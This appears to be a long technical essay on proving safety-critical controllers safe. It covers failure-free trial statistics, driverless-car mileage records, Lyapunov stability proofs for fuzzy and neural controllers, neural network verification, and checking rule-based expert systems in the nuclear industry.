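After a trial, it is tempting to argue that a controller is safe because nothing went wrong. The strength of that argument depends on the length of the trial. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it has to act, independently of the other times. It will then succeed n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To rule out a failure probability as high as p, engineers want a run so long that such a system would get through it only with some small probability α. Setting e^(−pn) equal to α and solving for n gives

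n = ln(1/α) ÷ p

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3. Engineers who want to show that a system fails less than once in 100 demands therefore need about 300 demands without a failure. An annex to part 7 of IEC 61508, in the edition reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, contains the same formula and gives 300 as the figure for SIL 1. Its table covers 95% and 99% confidence, and the formula extends it to 99.9%:

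| Failure probability to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 690 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 69,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 690,000 |

"95% confidence" means that a system with the stated failure probability would pass such a trial only 5% of the time, not that the tested system is 95% likely to be good enough.

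For a system that works continuously, the evidence is counted in hours instead of demands. A run of t hours without a dangerous failure shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/t per hour. BR1 was available for eight hours a day, so the fuzzy controller could have run for at most about 2,900 hours in its year. Even with no dangerous failures, that would rule out only failure rates above roughly one in 1,000 hours. The annex requires 3 million hours for SIL 1, or about 340 years of continuous operation. BR1's safety did not depend on such a record, because the reactor had separate safety rods for a fast shutdown.

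A long record of clean operation is also useless as evidence unless certain conditions hold. The annex lets engineers combine experience from several sites only if every site ran the identical version of the software, used it in a similar way and had an effective system for reporting failures. In a test, the inputs must occur in the same proportions as in real use, and each run must be independent of the others. The annex offers the method mainly for software such as operating systems and compilers, which many people run unchanged for years.

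MIT's simple controller shows why the pattern of use matters. If engineers had recorded 300 power increases without a failure, all with the rod starting in its usual position, the formula would have given them 95% confidence that the failure probability was below 1 in 100. That figure would have applied only to increases that started with the rod in that position. The controller could still have overshot the first time the rod started near the top of its travel.

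If one failure occurs during the trial, engineers need about 470 demands instead of 300 to support the same claim. If they then correct the fault, they have a new version, so on a strict reading the count restarts at zero.

### Driverless cars and the moving count

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a far longer record than any experimental reactor controller. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June of that year and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

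Injury crashes are common enough that a record of this length can support a comparison of rates. Deaths are much rarer, at roughly one for every 80 to 100 million miles on American roads. By the formula, a fleet would need to drive about 240 to 300 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no worse than average, and ten times as many to show that it is ten times safer. Waymo's mileage is therefore strong evidence about injuries, but it has only just become large enough that it could provide much evidence about deaths.

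A good average can also hide a weakness in particular conditions. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

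These events involved no crashes, so a count of injury crashes would omit them, even though they might have endangered a road crew. The annex's requirement to detect and report failures therefore depends on what engineers count as a failure. For a car, that has to include driving where the police have closed the road. Such situations are also rare, so hundreds of millions of ordinary miles may contain few examples.

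California's response amounted to staged permission in reverse, because the state reduced the cars' operating domain, the range of conditions in which they may work, without withdrawing permission altogether. A week later the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. BR1's fuzzy controller had a narrow domain from the start because it only held the power steady.

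Software updates are a bigger problem for the count than they were for fuzzy controllers. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new driving software every four weeks. Each version then covers 16 million miles. If a version has no serious failures over that distance, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate of serious failures is below about one per 5 million miles. The fleet's total mileage keeps growing, but it combines miles driven by different versions. Waymo, for example, has had problems to correct. Carscoops reported in November 2026 that the company had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet.

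Discarding all the miles driven before each update would be too strict, because most of the car is the same and experience with earlier versions is some evidence about the company's methods. How much those miles still count depends on how well engineers can limit the effects of a change. At BR1, someone who changed one entry in the rule table could list the power errors and rod positions affected. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, including inputs it used to handle well.

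Engineers can recover some evidence by running the new version of the software on recordings of past drives. This is offline comparison again, and it has the same weakness. If the new software brakes where the old one did not, the recording cannot show how the driver behind would have reacted. Engineers can simulate that reaction, but the evidence then depends on how well the simulation imitates drivers. Some miles on real roads are still necessary, and a company can begin with few cars, easy roads and a person at the wheel.

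### Nuclear regulators prepare for learned models

Nuclear regulators have begun to plan for learned models before many operators ask to use them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 defines levels of autonomy, from software that informs a human decision to machines that decide with no human involved. In 2024 the Commission and its British and Canadian counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. According to the paper, how much care a system needs depends mainly on the consequences if the AI fails and how much autonomy it has. On both measures, a program that sorts inspection pictures for an engineer needs less evidence than one that moves control rods.

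Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and Environment Agency have also piloted a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and developers examine a proposed use together before anyone applies for permission. They can agree early on what evidence the regulator will want, including which failures to count and how to treat a new version of the model. The sandbox comes before the first stage of the route that BR1 took, so a developer with a convincing plan still has to run the model offline and then persuade the regulator to let it control the reactor in closed loop.

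## Proofs that a fuzzy controller is stable

A trial without failures is evidence only about the conditions that occurred in it. A stability proof shows mathematically that a controlled system returns towards its target from every state in a stated region, including states that no trial reached. Control engineers were used to having such proofs, and many distrusted fuzzy control because its designers could not supply one.

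### The objection and the reply

*Some Crisp Thoughts on the Fuzzy versus Conventional Control Debate* (Abramovitch, 1999) gives an eyewitness account of a 1998 public debate between Zadeh and Michael Athans, who was known for his work in optimal control. Athans argued that rules of Mamdani's kind come from no explicit model of the plant, so engineers can say little about their stability. He also doubted that human operators were worth copying, since control theory exists because people are often poor controllers. Karl Åström, on the panel, asked whether anyone could design effective controllers without differential equations. Zadeh replied that there was a model, a fuzzy one in the designer's head.

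A stability proof has to calculate what the plant will do next, which requires a model of the plant. Much of fuzzy control's appeal for plants such as cement kilns was that it didn't need one. *Stability Analysis and Stabilization of Fuzzy State Space Models* (Zhu, 2006) traces most of the criticism of fuzzy control to the lack of a general method for analysing its stability.

Zadeh gave a better answer in an earlier interview, Computer Design's *Fuzzy Logic Is Anything but Fuzzy* (1992). He argued that classical proofs rest on assumptions, such as a linearised plant, that are hard to check on real equipment. He conceded that stability theory was less developed for fuzzy systems, but said that engineers made up for this with simulation, and that the Sendai subway's record since 1987 was "stronger testimony than theory". He is right about the assumptions, and the same problem affects every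 proof described below. The Sendai record is weaker support, because it covers one controller on one line and doesn't show that the next design will be stable.

### A plant model made of linear pieces

In 1985 Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno published a way to supply the missing model, by using fuzzy rules to describe the plant. Each rule of a Takagi-Sugeno model gives a linear model that holds in some range of conditions. Tanaka and Wang (2001), in *Fuzzy Control Systems Design and Analysis*, write the whole model as a weighted sum:

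x(k+1) = Σ hᵢ (Aᵢ x(k) + Bᵢ u(k))

Here x(k) is the state at step k, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and u(k) is the controller's command. Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the constant matrices of rule i's linear model. The weight hᵢ is the degree to which rule i fires, scaled so that the weights add to 1.

A fuzzy model that blends linear rules can represent a nonlinear system exactly. For example, the torque of gravity on a pendulum is proportional to the sine of its angle. Between −90 and 90 degrees, the sine is between 0.64 and 1 times the angle in radians, so one rule can use the factor 1 and another the factor 0.64. At 60 degrees the true factor is 0.83, which the model reproduces by weighting the two rules 0.52 and 0.48. The membership functions that set these weights come from the pendulum's equation rather than from an operator's idea of a small angle.

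The controller then gets one linear control rule for each rule of the plant model and blends them with the same weights. Athans criticized this second generation of fuzzy control too. He called it ad hoc, said that most conventional methods of switching between linear controllers did better, and compared it to a donkey getting out to push a Ferrari. The method did answer the objection about proof, but it required a plant model after all.

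### A quantity that always falls

The proofs use an idea that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom, and we know this without calculating its path. To prove that a controlled system is stable, engineers look for a quantity V, similar to the ball's energy, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and lower after every step. V is now called a Lyapunov function.

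The usual choice is V = xᵀPx, a weighted sum of the squares and products of the state variables, with the weights in a symmetric matrix P. If V is positive for every state except the target, P is called positive definite. Let Aᵢ now include the controller's response, so that rule i alone moves the state from x to Aᵢx. One step then changes V by

xᵀ(AᵢᵀPAᵢ − P)x

Tanaka and Sugeno (1992), in *Stability analysis and design of fuzzy control systems*, showed that the blended system is stable if one positive definite matrix P makes AᵢᵀPAᵢ − P negative definite for every rule i. Under this condition, each rule alone would lower V(x) = xᵀPx from every state except the target. Engineers don't have to check the blends separately, because any mixture of the rules lowers V too. V is convex, so its value at a weighted average of points is never above the weighted average of its values at those points.

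### Two stable rules that are unstable together

It would be convenient if stable rules always made a stable system. Kosko (1998), in *Global Stability of Generalized Additive Fuzzy Systems*, recounts a two-rule example by Tanaka in which they do not:

- Rule 1: next value = current value − 0.5 × previous value
- Rule 2: next value = −current value − 0.5 × previous value

With the current and previous values as the state, and a semicolon between the rows, the matrices are A₁ = [1, −0.5; 1, 0] and A₂ = [−1, −0.5; 1, 0]. The eigenvalues of a matrix show how fast repeated steps shrink or enlarge a disturbance, and a system with a single rule is stable if they are all smaller than 1 in size. Both matrices have eigenvalues of size 0.71. The table starts with a current value of 1 and a previous value of 0:

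| Step | Rule 1 alone | Rule 2 alone | Rules 1 and 2 in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 2.75 |
| 6 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −5.13 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 9.56 |

Alternating the rules soon multiplies the disturbance by about 1.87 every two steps, because the product A₂A₁ has an eigenvalue of −1.87.

Each rule has its own Lyapunov function. With x as the current value and y as the previous one, V = 3x² − 2xy + y² falls by x² + 0.25y² at every step under rule 1. From the starting state in the table, V falls from 3 to 2 to 0.75. But one step of rule 2 from the same state raises V from 3 to 6. No choice of P gives a V that works for both rules, because such a V would have to fall at every step in the table's last column, where the values grow without limit.

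Zhu generalized this test by proving that if a common P exists, all eigenvalues of every product and every average of the rule matrices have magnitude less than 1. In Tanaka's example, the largest eigenvalue magnitude of the average is 0.71, but that of the product is at least 1, so no common P exists.

Whether a real fuzzy system falls into such a pattern depends on its membership functions. Kosko reports that the system was unstable with the trapezoidal sets Tanaka chose.

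### Finding P by computer

Standard optimisation software can efficiently find a common P or show that none exists, except in borderline cases where rounding errors can make the result unclear. For two state variables, P contains only three unknown numbers. These enter the conditions linearly, so engineers call the conditions linear matrix inequalities. The solutions form a single convex set, with no separate pockets where a search could get stuck. Kosko wrote in 1998 that the odds of finding a common P fell with each added rule and that there was no known way to find one, but the second claim was already out of date.

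Tanaka and Wang based a design method on this, in which a computer finds the control rules and P together. Their book applies the method to balancing a pendulum on a cart and to steering a vehicle with three trailers without jack-knifing it.

Kosko's second point still holds. When several rules fire at once, the control rule meant for one linear model also acts on the others, so the usual method checks each pair of rules as well as each rule alone. Two rules give 3 conditions and ten rules give 55, and the same matrix P has to satisfy them all.

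### Why a stable system can fail the test

The search for a common P takes no account of the membership functions. In Tanaka's example, blending the rules gives

next value = (h₁ − h₂) × current value − 0.5 × previous value

Suppose the membership functions keep both weights between 0.3 and 0.7. The factor on the current value then never exceeds 0.4 in size, so each new value is at most 0.9 times the larger of the last two, and any disturbance dies out. The system is stable, but it fails the test on A₁ and A₂ because that test also covers weights of 0 and 1, which never occur. The model passes if it is rewritten with factors of 0.4 and −0.4 as its extremes, since V = x² + 0.6y² works for both.

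Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a system is unstable. *On the Local Quadratic Stability of T-S Fuzzy Systems* (2023) lists several reasons why such tests are too strict. The same matrix has to work for every rule, the calculation replaces infinitely many conditions with a few stronger ones, and engineers may ask for stability over a large region when the plant is stable only near its target.

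Later methods relax the test by using more information. Tanaka and Wang drop the joint condition for any two rules that never fire together. Zhu uses the range in which each rule applies, and can prove some systems stable even though one of their rules would be unstable alone. *Stabilization of Itô Stochastic T-S Models via Line Integral* (2020) replaces the single quadratic V with a more flexible function. *Harnessing Membership Function Dynamics for Stability Analysis of T-S Fuzzy Systems* (2024) accounts for how the membership functions change as the plant's state changes.

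Another approach is to keep the operator's rules of thumb and require each one to make the plant stable under the same Lyapunov function (Wong, Leung and Tam, 1998, *Lyapunov-Function-Based Design of Fuzzy Logic Controllers*). This needs no fuzzy model of the plant, so there are fewer cases to check.

### What the proof leaves out

Take an invented plant whose deviation from its target grows by 20% a step if nobody intervenes. A controller subtracts 70% of the measured deviation, which leaves half of it after each step. V = x² falls every time, so the proof is easy. Each of these departures from the model undoes it:

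- **Model error.** If the valve has only a quarter of its expected effect, the deviation grows by 2.5% a step.
- **Delay.** If the controller acts on a measurement two steps old, the deviation swings back and forth with growing size.
- **Actuator limits.** If the controller can subtract at most 1 unit a step, it cannot recover from a deviation above 5 units. At 6 units the deviation grows to 7.2, and the controller brings it down only to 6.2.

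Tanaka and Wang devote chapters to uncertain models, delays and limits on the controller's command, so a stability proof can cover all three if engineers know how large each may be. MIT's simple reactor controller reached an actuator limit of this kind when its control rod started near the top of its travel.

Sensor faults and wrong targets are harder to include. If the sensor in the invented plant reads 5 units low, the plant settles 7 units above its target, and V, calculated from the false reading, does not reflect the true deviation. If someone has set a dangerous target, the proof shows that the plant will reach it. Stability also concerns where the plant ends up, not every limit it may cross on the way. The control barrier functions described earlier address those limits.

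### Proofs and licences

Many academic papers offered such proofs, but they played little visible part in licensing. The published grounds for approving the systems described so far were simulations and test runs in Sendai, the reactivity constraint at MIT, and limited permission at BR1. Ruan cites a 1996 paper in which G.H. Schildt held that enough stability theory existed to give fuzzy controllers a good chance in safety-critical process control. Yet Ruan's own project looked to closed-loop testing to validate BR1's rules.

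One obstacle was that Tanaka and Sugeno's theorem requires a linear model for each rule, but BR1's rule table, like the kiln rules, came from operators. Regulators may also have had little reason to ask for a proof where a separate protection system enforced the limits, although the published accounts do not settle this.

### Training a neural network to find the proof

The simple search for P usually doesn't work with a neural controller, because the controlled plant no longer divides into a few linear pieces. Researchers often train a second network to serve as V instead. The training program picks sample states, calculates the next state from the plant model, and adjusts both networks wherever V does not decrease.

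This is not yet a proof, because the samples are isolated points in a continuous space and V could still rise between them, as *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out. A solver therefore searches the whole region for a state that breaks the conditions. Any state it finds can go back into the training data for another round. If the solver proves that no such state exists, V is a certificate for that region, and the plant returns to its target from any starting point inside a "bowl" of V that fits within the region.

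*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet. A solver called dReal confirmed the controller's certificate throughout a stated region of three state variables. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports checks 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal's, and certified regions 5 to 150,000 times larger in volume than those of earlier methods. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) builds the second network so that V is always positive away from the target, which leaves the solver fewer conditions to check.

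The number of state variables remains the main obstacle. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers* leaves larger systems to future work, and *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verifying them an open challenge for the field. A grid with 100 points per axis has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. Solvers don't check every point, but the space they have to cover grows in the same way.

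### How a verifier checks a network

Many verifiers bound what a network can output. For example, a small network might take an input x between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x if it is positive and 0 otherwise, another does the same for −x, and the network adds the two results. An engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so the verifier's first bound on the sum is 2, which is too loose to prove this. The verifier then splits the input range at zero. In each half, one of the units always outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1, which is within the limit.

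Large networks may need a great many splits, because each unit that can be on or off may double the number of cases. Modern verifiers use tighter bounds to reduce the number of cases, and they check many cases at once on graphics processors.

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace its very large table of manoeuvres. In 2017, researchers used a solver called Reluplex to prove several properties of these networks. One was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

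ACAS Xu is still one of the problems in an annual competition for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give the size of each problem set and the total time allowed, from which the averages in this table follow:

| Problem set | Parameters in a network | Inputs | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
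| Stability of a small drone | 275 | 6 | 27 seconds |
| Certificates for other control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 90 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes |

Verifiers attempt networks of these sizes, but they score nothing on a problem if they run out of time. The parameter count can also mislead. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that some of the VGG16 problems let only one pixel vary, which is a much smaller claim than one about every pixel. The proposers of the vision transformers cut them to two or three layers to make them manageable. The networks most relevant to stability proofs are the smallest in the table, and Ladner and colleagues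 still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

For larger networks, one of the competing tools can fall back on a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Such a guarantee may be useful evidence, but it no longer covers every state.

A verifier is software and can give wrong answers. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, took second place in 2026. Even a correct verifier may model the network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at every step, so a result very close to a limit can change from one computer to another.

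### A plant model and a property to prove

The ACAS Xu property concerns a single piece of advice. Proving that two aircraft will not collide also requires a model of how both move after the advice, including how the other aircraft might turn. Without a plant model, a verifier can show what a controller will command, but not how the controlled system will respond.

The model may itself be a network. In the competition's drone problem, a small network trained to approximate a drone flying in a vertical plane replaces the equations of motion, which makes the problem easier for verifiers. The proof then applies to the network, and engineers would have to bound the difference between the network and the drone to extend it to the drone. They would also need to repeat the verification whenever they retrained the controller, and controllers that adapt in service would need a different kind of proof.

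Someone also has to write down the property to be proved. Engineers can do this for a Collins Aerospace network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component. They can require the estimate to stay within a given range for given sensor readings, or to move in the right direction when certain readings rise. The company offered the network to the competition partly because aviation authorities will want such assurance before they approve learned software.

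Image classifiers have no such specification, so verifiers are usually used to prove robustness instead. The verifier takes a picture with a known label and proves that no small change to its pixels, such as one brightness level in 255, will change the classifier's answer. The proof covers only that picture and its small variations, so it doesn't show that the classifier will recognize a pedestrian in an unfamiliar pose.

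Another competition problem avoids this difficulty for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Its designers added a second network that generates the controller's camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the surroundings. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, and engineers can state properties in terms of where the aircraft is. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a wet taxiway at night.

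## Checking the rules of an expert system

An expert system seemed easier to review than a neural network. A reactor operator who cannot program can still read a rule, compare it with the plant's procedures and object to it. The inference engine that applies the rules is ordinary software, which developers can test once and reuse in other systems. Nobody can judge a network by looking at its weights, so a network verifier needs a precisely stated property to prove.

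Readable rules let a specialist judge whether each one is right. But someone who has read all the rules may still be unable to predict what the program will do, because rules pass their conclusions to one another.

### Six rules and their faults

Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, sort the faults of a rule base into redundancy, conflict, circularity and missing knowledge. Here is an invented rule base for a pump that pushes cooling water through a filter into a vessel:

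1. If the flow is low and the pressure before the filter is high, the filter is clogged.
2. If the flow is low, the filter is clogged.
3. If the filter is clogged, switch the pump off.
4. If the flow is low and the vessel is hot, switch the pump on.
5. If the pump is off, the flow is low.
6. If the filter is blocked, call a technician.

| Fault | Definition | In the six rules |
|---|---|---|
| Subsumed rule | A more general rule already covers it | Rule 2 covers every case of rule 1 |
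| Conflict | The same inputs lead to incompatible conclusions | With low flow and a hot vessel, rules 2 and 3 switch the pump off and rule 4 switches it on |
| Circularity | A chain of rules leads back to its start | Low flow leads to a clogged filter, then to the pump being off, then to low flow |
| Unreachable rule | Its condition can never hold | No rule or instrument describes the filter as "blocked", so rule 6 never fires |
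| Missing rule | Some possible inputs lead to no conclusion | With the pump on and normal flow, no rule fires, even if the vessel is hot |

If a technician switches the pump off for maintenance, the program concludes that the filter is clogged and that the pump should stay off. A reviewer reading one rule at a time would probably still pass rule 5, because a pump that is off does produce low flow.

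Preece and colleagues treat such anomalies as symptoms that a person still has to diagnose. Rule 1 is redundant, but it should stay and rule 2 should be deleted, because low flow has many causes, whereas high pressure before the filter indicates a clog. Rule 5 can also be deleted because the flow meter already measures the flow. The rules still conflict when the flow is low, the pressure is high and the vessel is hot, so a specialist has to decide whether protecting the pump or cooling the vessel takes priority.

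A rule is redundant if removing it changes none of the program's final conclusions. Subsumed rules are one kind of redundant rule, and shortcuts are another. In the original set, the shortcut "if the flow is low, switch the pump off" would add nothing to rules 2 and 3, though a programmer might include it to save computing time. If someone later deleted rule 2, the shortcut would preserve the mistake.

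### What a checking program can find

The simplest checkers compare rules in pairs. CHECK, which Lockheed developed in the mid-1980s, recorded whether the conditions of two rules were the same, overlapping or contradictory, and compared their conclusions in the same way. A rule base of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. EPRI's emergency procedure tracker has 601 rules and therefore 180,300 pairs, which a computer can easily compare but are far too many for a person.

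Comparing rules in pairs shows that rule 2 subsumes rule 1, but it can miss a conflict that arises through a chain of rules. Rules 3 and 4 do not appear to conflict, because rule 3 depends on the filter and rule 4 on the flow and the vessel. KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, found such conflicts by tracing each conclusion back to the inputs that produce it. With rules 2 and 5 removed, "pump off" traces back to low flow with high pressure, and "pump on" to low flow with a hot vessel. Both sets of inputs can occur together, so the program reports a conflict. The method works only on a rule base without loops, so the developer has to remove any loops first.

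A checker also needs facts that the rules do not contain. For example, the rules do not state that a tank cannot be empty and overflowing at once, so a specialist has to list such impossible combinations.

Checkers found faults in expert systems built for real work. Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* reports results for COVER, a checker from Concordia University in Montreal. In a British health service planning system with 405 rules and other objects, COVER found 40 conflicts, 17 gaps, 5 redundancies and 4 loops. Preece reports that all four systems examined with COVER contained genuine and potentially serious faults, though some anomalies may have been harmless.

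### Too many combinations to check

To find every missing rule by brute force, a checker has to try every combination of inputs. If there are p inputs and each can take m values, there are mᵖ combinations. The times below assume that a computer checks a million combinations a second:

| Inputs | Two values each | Three values each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 (instant) | 59,049 (instant) |
| 20 | 1 million (1 second) | 3.5 billion (58 minutes) |
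| 40 | 1.1 trillion (13 days) | 12 billion billion (385,000 years) |

A computer a thousand times faster can check all the combinations of only about ten more yes-or-no inputs in the same time. EPRI's tracker took in 380 plant readings. Even if each reading could only be normal or abnormal, the number of combinations would have 115 digits.

Developers can reduce the number of checks by dividing the rules into groups that do not affect one another. Forty yes-or-no inputs in four separate groups of ten need only 4,096 checks. Stanford University developed the first program for these checks in 1982, and it relied on such groups in ONCOCIN, an expert system for cancer treatment. But some rule bases are harder to divide. Preece and colleagues had two, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90% of the rules set the same output, so grouping by output would have left nearly all the rules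 together.

Modern logic solvers can often eliminate many combinations at once, as network verifiers do, though they can still fail on hard cases. Passing a completeness check shows only that at least one rule fires in every case, and that rule may be the wrong one. In the pump example, rule 2 fires whenever the flow is low, but its diagnosis is often wrong.

### The American nuclear programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and EPRI paid for the most thorough attempt to turn rule checking into an industrial procedure. Their contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, produced eight volumes of guidelines, which the Commission published in 1995 as NUREG/CR-6316.

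The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* reports that V&V was much less established for expert systems than for conventional software. Developers who did any V&V usually waited until the whole system was finished and then tried it on cases without a systematic plan. The commission's contractor had surveyed developers' practices through telephone interviews, site visits and a literature search.

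In an earlier task, SAIC had reviewed the V&V methods used for conventional software, and the project evaluated 153 of them against 52 types of defect. According to EPRI's edition of the *Guidelines*, the methods worked well for every part of an expert system except the knowledge base, which holds the rules. The knowledge base, which made an expert system easy to read, therefore needed new methods of checking.

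The finished guidelines are a set of 16 packages. EPRI explains that the user chooses one by answering three questions:

- Is the system at the requirements, design or implementation stage?
- Is the user checking the whole system, the knowledge base, a reusable part such as the inference engine, or conventional software?
- How strict does the V&V have to be, given the system's complexity and how much depends on it?

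The package then lists methods in order, the qualifications reviewers need, and the criteria for accepting, conditionally accepting or rejecting the system. Step-by-step procedures cover the 11 methods that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes as the most important or the least well explained elsewhere. So a utility could demand more of a system that gives advice in emergencies than of one that schedules maintenance.

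The next step was to run validation scenarios, which are realistic tests of the complete system in situations known to be difficult. In their volume on scenarios, Mirsky, Hayes and Miller collected information on 39 validations of nuclear software and found no standard or regulation on how many scenarios to run or of what type. They sorted scenarios into six types and ranked those from plants first and those from test facilities second. The lowest-ranked type, regression, repeats trusted scenarios after a change to show that the rest of the program still works.

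The method was tried on two real expert systems. One was an early, generic version of an emergency procedure tracker for boiling water reactors, and a later version was installed at the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan. The other reported to the Commission's emergency centre on how well a pressurised water reactor was maintaining its critical safety functions. Mirsky and colleagues judged the method effective, but only if an experienced nuclear engineer made the final choice of scenarios.

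Scenarios test how all the rules behave together, which reviewers cannot determine by reading the rules. But scenarios only sample that behaviour, and they are designed to stay within the system's intended range of use. The earlier checks were meant to find faults outside that range.

### An experiment with planted faults

SAIC also tested whether people could find faults in a rule base, and whether checking tools helped. The sponsors described the experiment as the first known behavioural test of any kind of verification and validation. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, it lasted three days and had 20 participants from three nuclear utilities, the Commission's training centre, the University of Maryland, SAIC and the engineering contractor EG&G Idaho.

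The participants worked on the same two expert systems, ten on each. SAIC had planted faults in both. All the participants learned four methods and used them in sequence. In some methods, they grouped the system's requirements and traced each one to the rules that should fulfil it. In others, they inspected the rules directly for errors. On each system, five people used the best manual version of the methods, and the other five also received the results of automated checks. EPRI reports that the four groups had similar experience in nuclear engineering and software.

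One tool, VERITE, was an improved version of COVER. The other, MetaCheck, was a simulation of a more advanced tool, which drew on extra engineering information about the two systems. Preece gives the results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted faults found with VERITE | 59% |
| Planted faults found with MetaCheck | 69% |
| Faults found with a tool, compared with no tool | Almost twice as many |
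| Time taken with a tool | 18% less |
| False alarms with a tool | Half as many |

These figures imply that people without a tool found only about a third of the faults, although they had training, relevant experience and readable rules. Tools helped a great deal, but people using VERITE still missed 41% of the faults. The best result came from a tool that existed only as a simulation, and its advantage suggests that a checker needs information about the plant as well as the logic of the rules. Each group had five people, so the percentages are uncertain. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than those developers make by accident.

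In *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet compared inspecting the rules with running the program, using a 207-rule system that advised operators on satellite batteries. They planted about 25 faults in each of three copies and tried a consistency checker, a completeness checker and a program that generated test cases. Together, the three tools revealed at least 61% of the faults in every copy. At least half of the faults found in each copy were each found by only one of the tools, so dropping any tool would have left more faults undiscovered.

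The tools were worst at catching wrong numbers. If someone mistypes a cooling limit of 55 degrees an hour as 95, the rule is still consistent with the others and no rule is missing. A test case exposes the error only if it uses a rate between 55 and 95. The test generator did not target such values, and its largest set, with 38 cases, was expected to fire just 46% of the rules. The researchers could also compare each faulty copy with a corrected original, which ordinary developers cannot do.

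Testing found many more faults than a basic pairwise checker did in a small rule base. Preece describes a University of Minnesota study in which researchers planted faults in a 41-rule system for making computer chips. Tests based on the system's intended functions found between 62% and 92% of the faults, depending on the stage at which the faults had entered. The pairwise checker found between 19% and 38%. The system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rarely true of industrial rule bases.

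### What developers did in practice

Few developers were as systematic as the researchers in these experiments. In the early 1990s, Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert surveyed people from 60 expert system projects for NASA, most of them in aerospace (*Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*). They found that 52% of the systems had no documented requirements. Without them, a reviewer could still judge whether a rule looked sensible, but not whether the program did what it was supposed to do.

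In 59% of cases, a specialist in the subject checked the knowledge base. Preece calls this method, inspection, the most common among business developers and arguably the least reliable. Kelley and colleagues cite the "knowledge engineering paradox", that the more competent experts become, the less able they are to describe what they know. A specialist may therefore approve a rule that matches the textbook but not the way they work.

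Among their methods, 44% of respondents included structural testing, which aims to exercise every part of the knowledge base. In interviews, however, many developers said they had not measured how many rules their tests fired. They generally tested each rule as if it were independent of the others and did not appear to test how rules interacted.

Of the respondents who gave an opinion, 96% nevertheless thought their expert system was at least as reliable as typical conventional software. But 62% estimated that it was less accurate than the human expert, and 63% named test coverage as a problem. Most of these systems were separate from the larger software around them, which may have made informal checking seem sufficient.

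### Small rule bases and the behaviour of the whole

Schildt argued that fuzzy controllers could avoid much of this difficulty because they need few rules. Ruan summarises the argument by dividing the software into standard fuzzy routines, a real-time operating system and the contents of the rule base. On this account, engineers can verify the standard parts separately, and the rule base is small enough to check in full. Schildt's design also included monitoring functions and a watchdog, a timer that detects when a program has stopped responding.

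The argument works for a controller like BR1's, with two inputs and 35 situations. Engineers can read every entry, calculate the command across the whole range of both inputs and plot it as a surface. But a third input with five grades would make 175 situations and a fourth 875, so the advantage disappears as inputs are added. The surface also shows only what the controller commands, not how the plant responds. Tanaka's example showed that two rules that are each stable can make the plant unstable together, and nobody would notice this by reading them.

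Reviewers of expert systems mostly relied on being able to read each rule, which both inspection and rule-by-rule testing require. The surveys contain little evidence that developers foresaw how all the rules would behave together, and the nuclear programme relied on running scenarios to find out.

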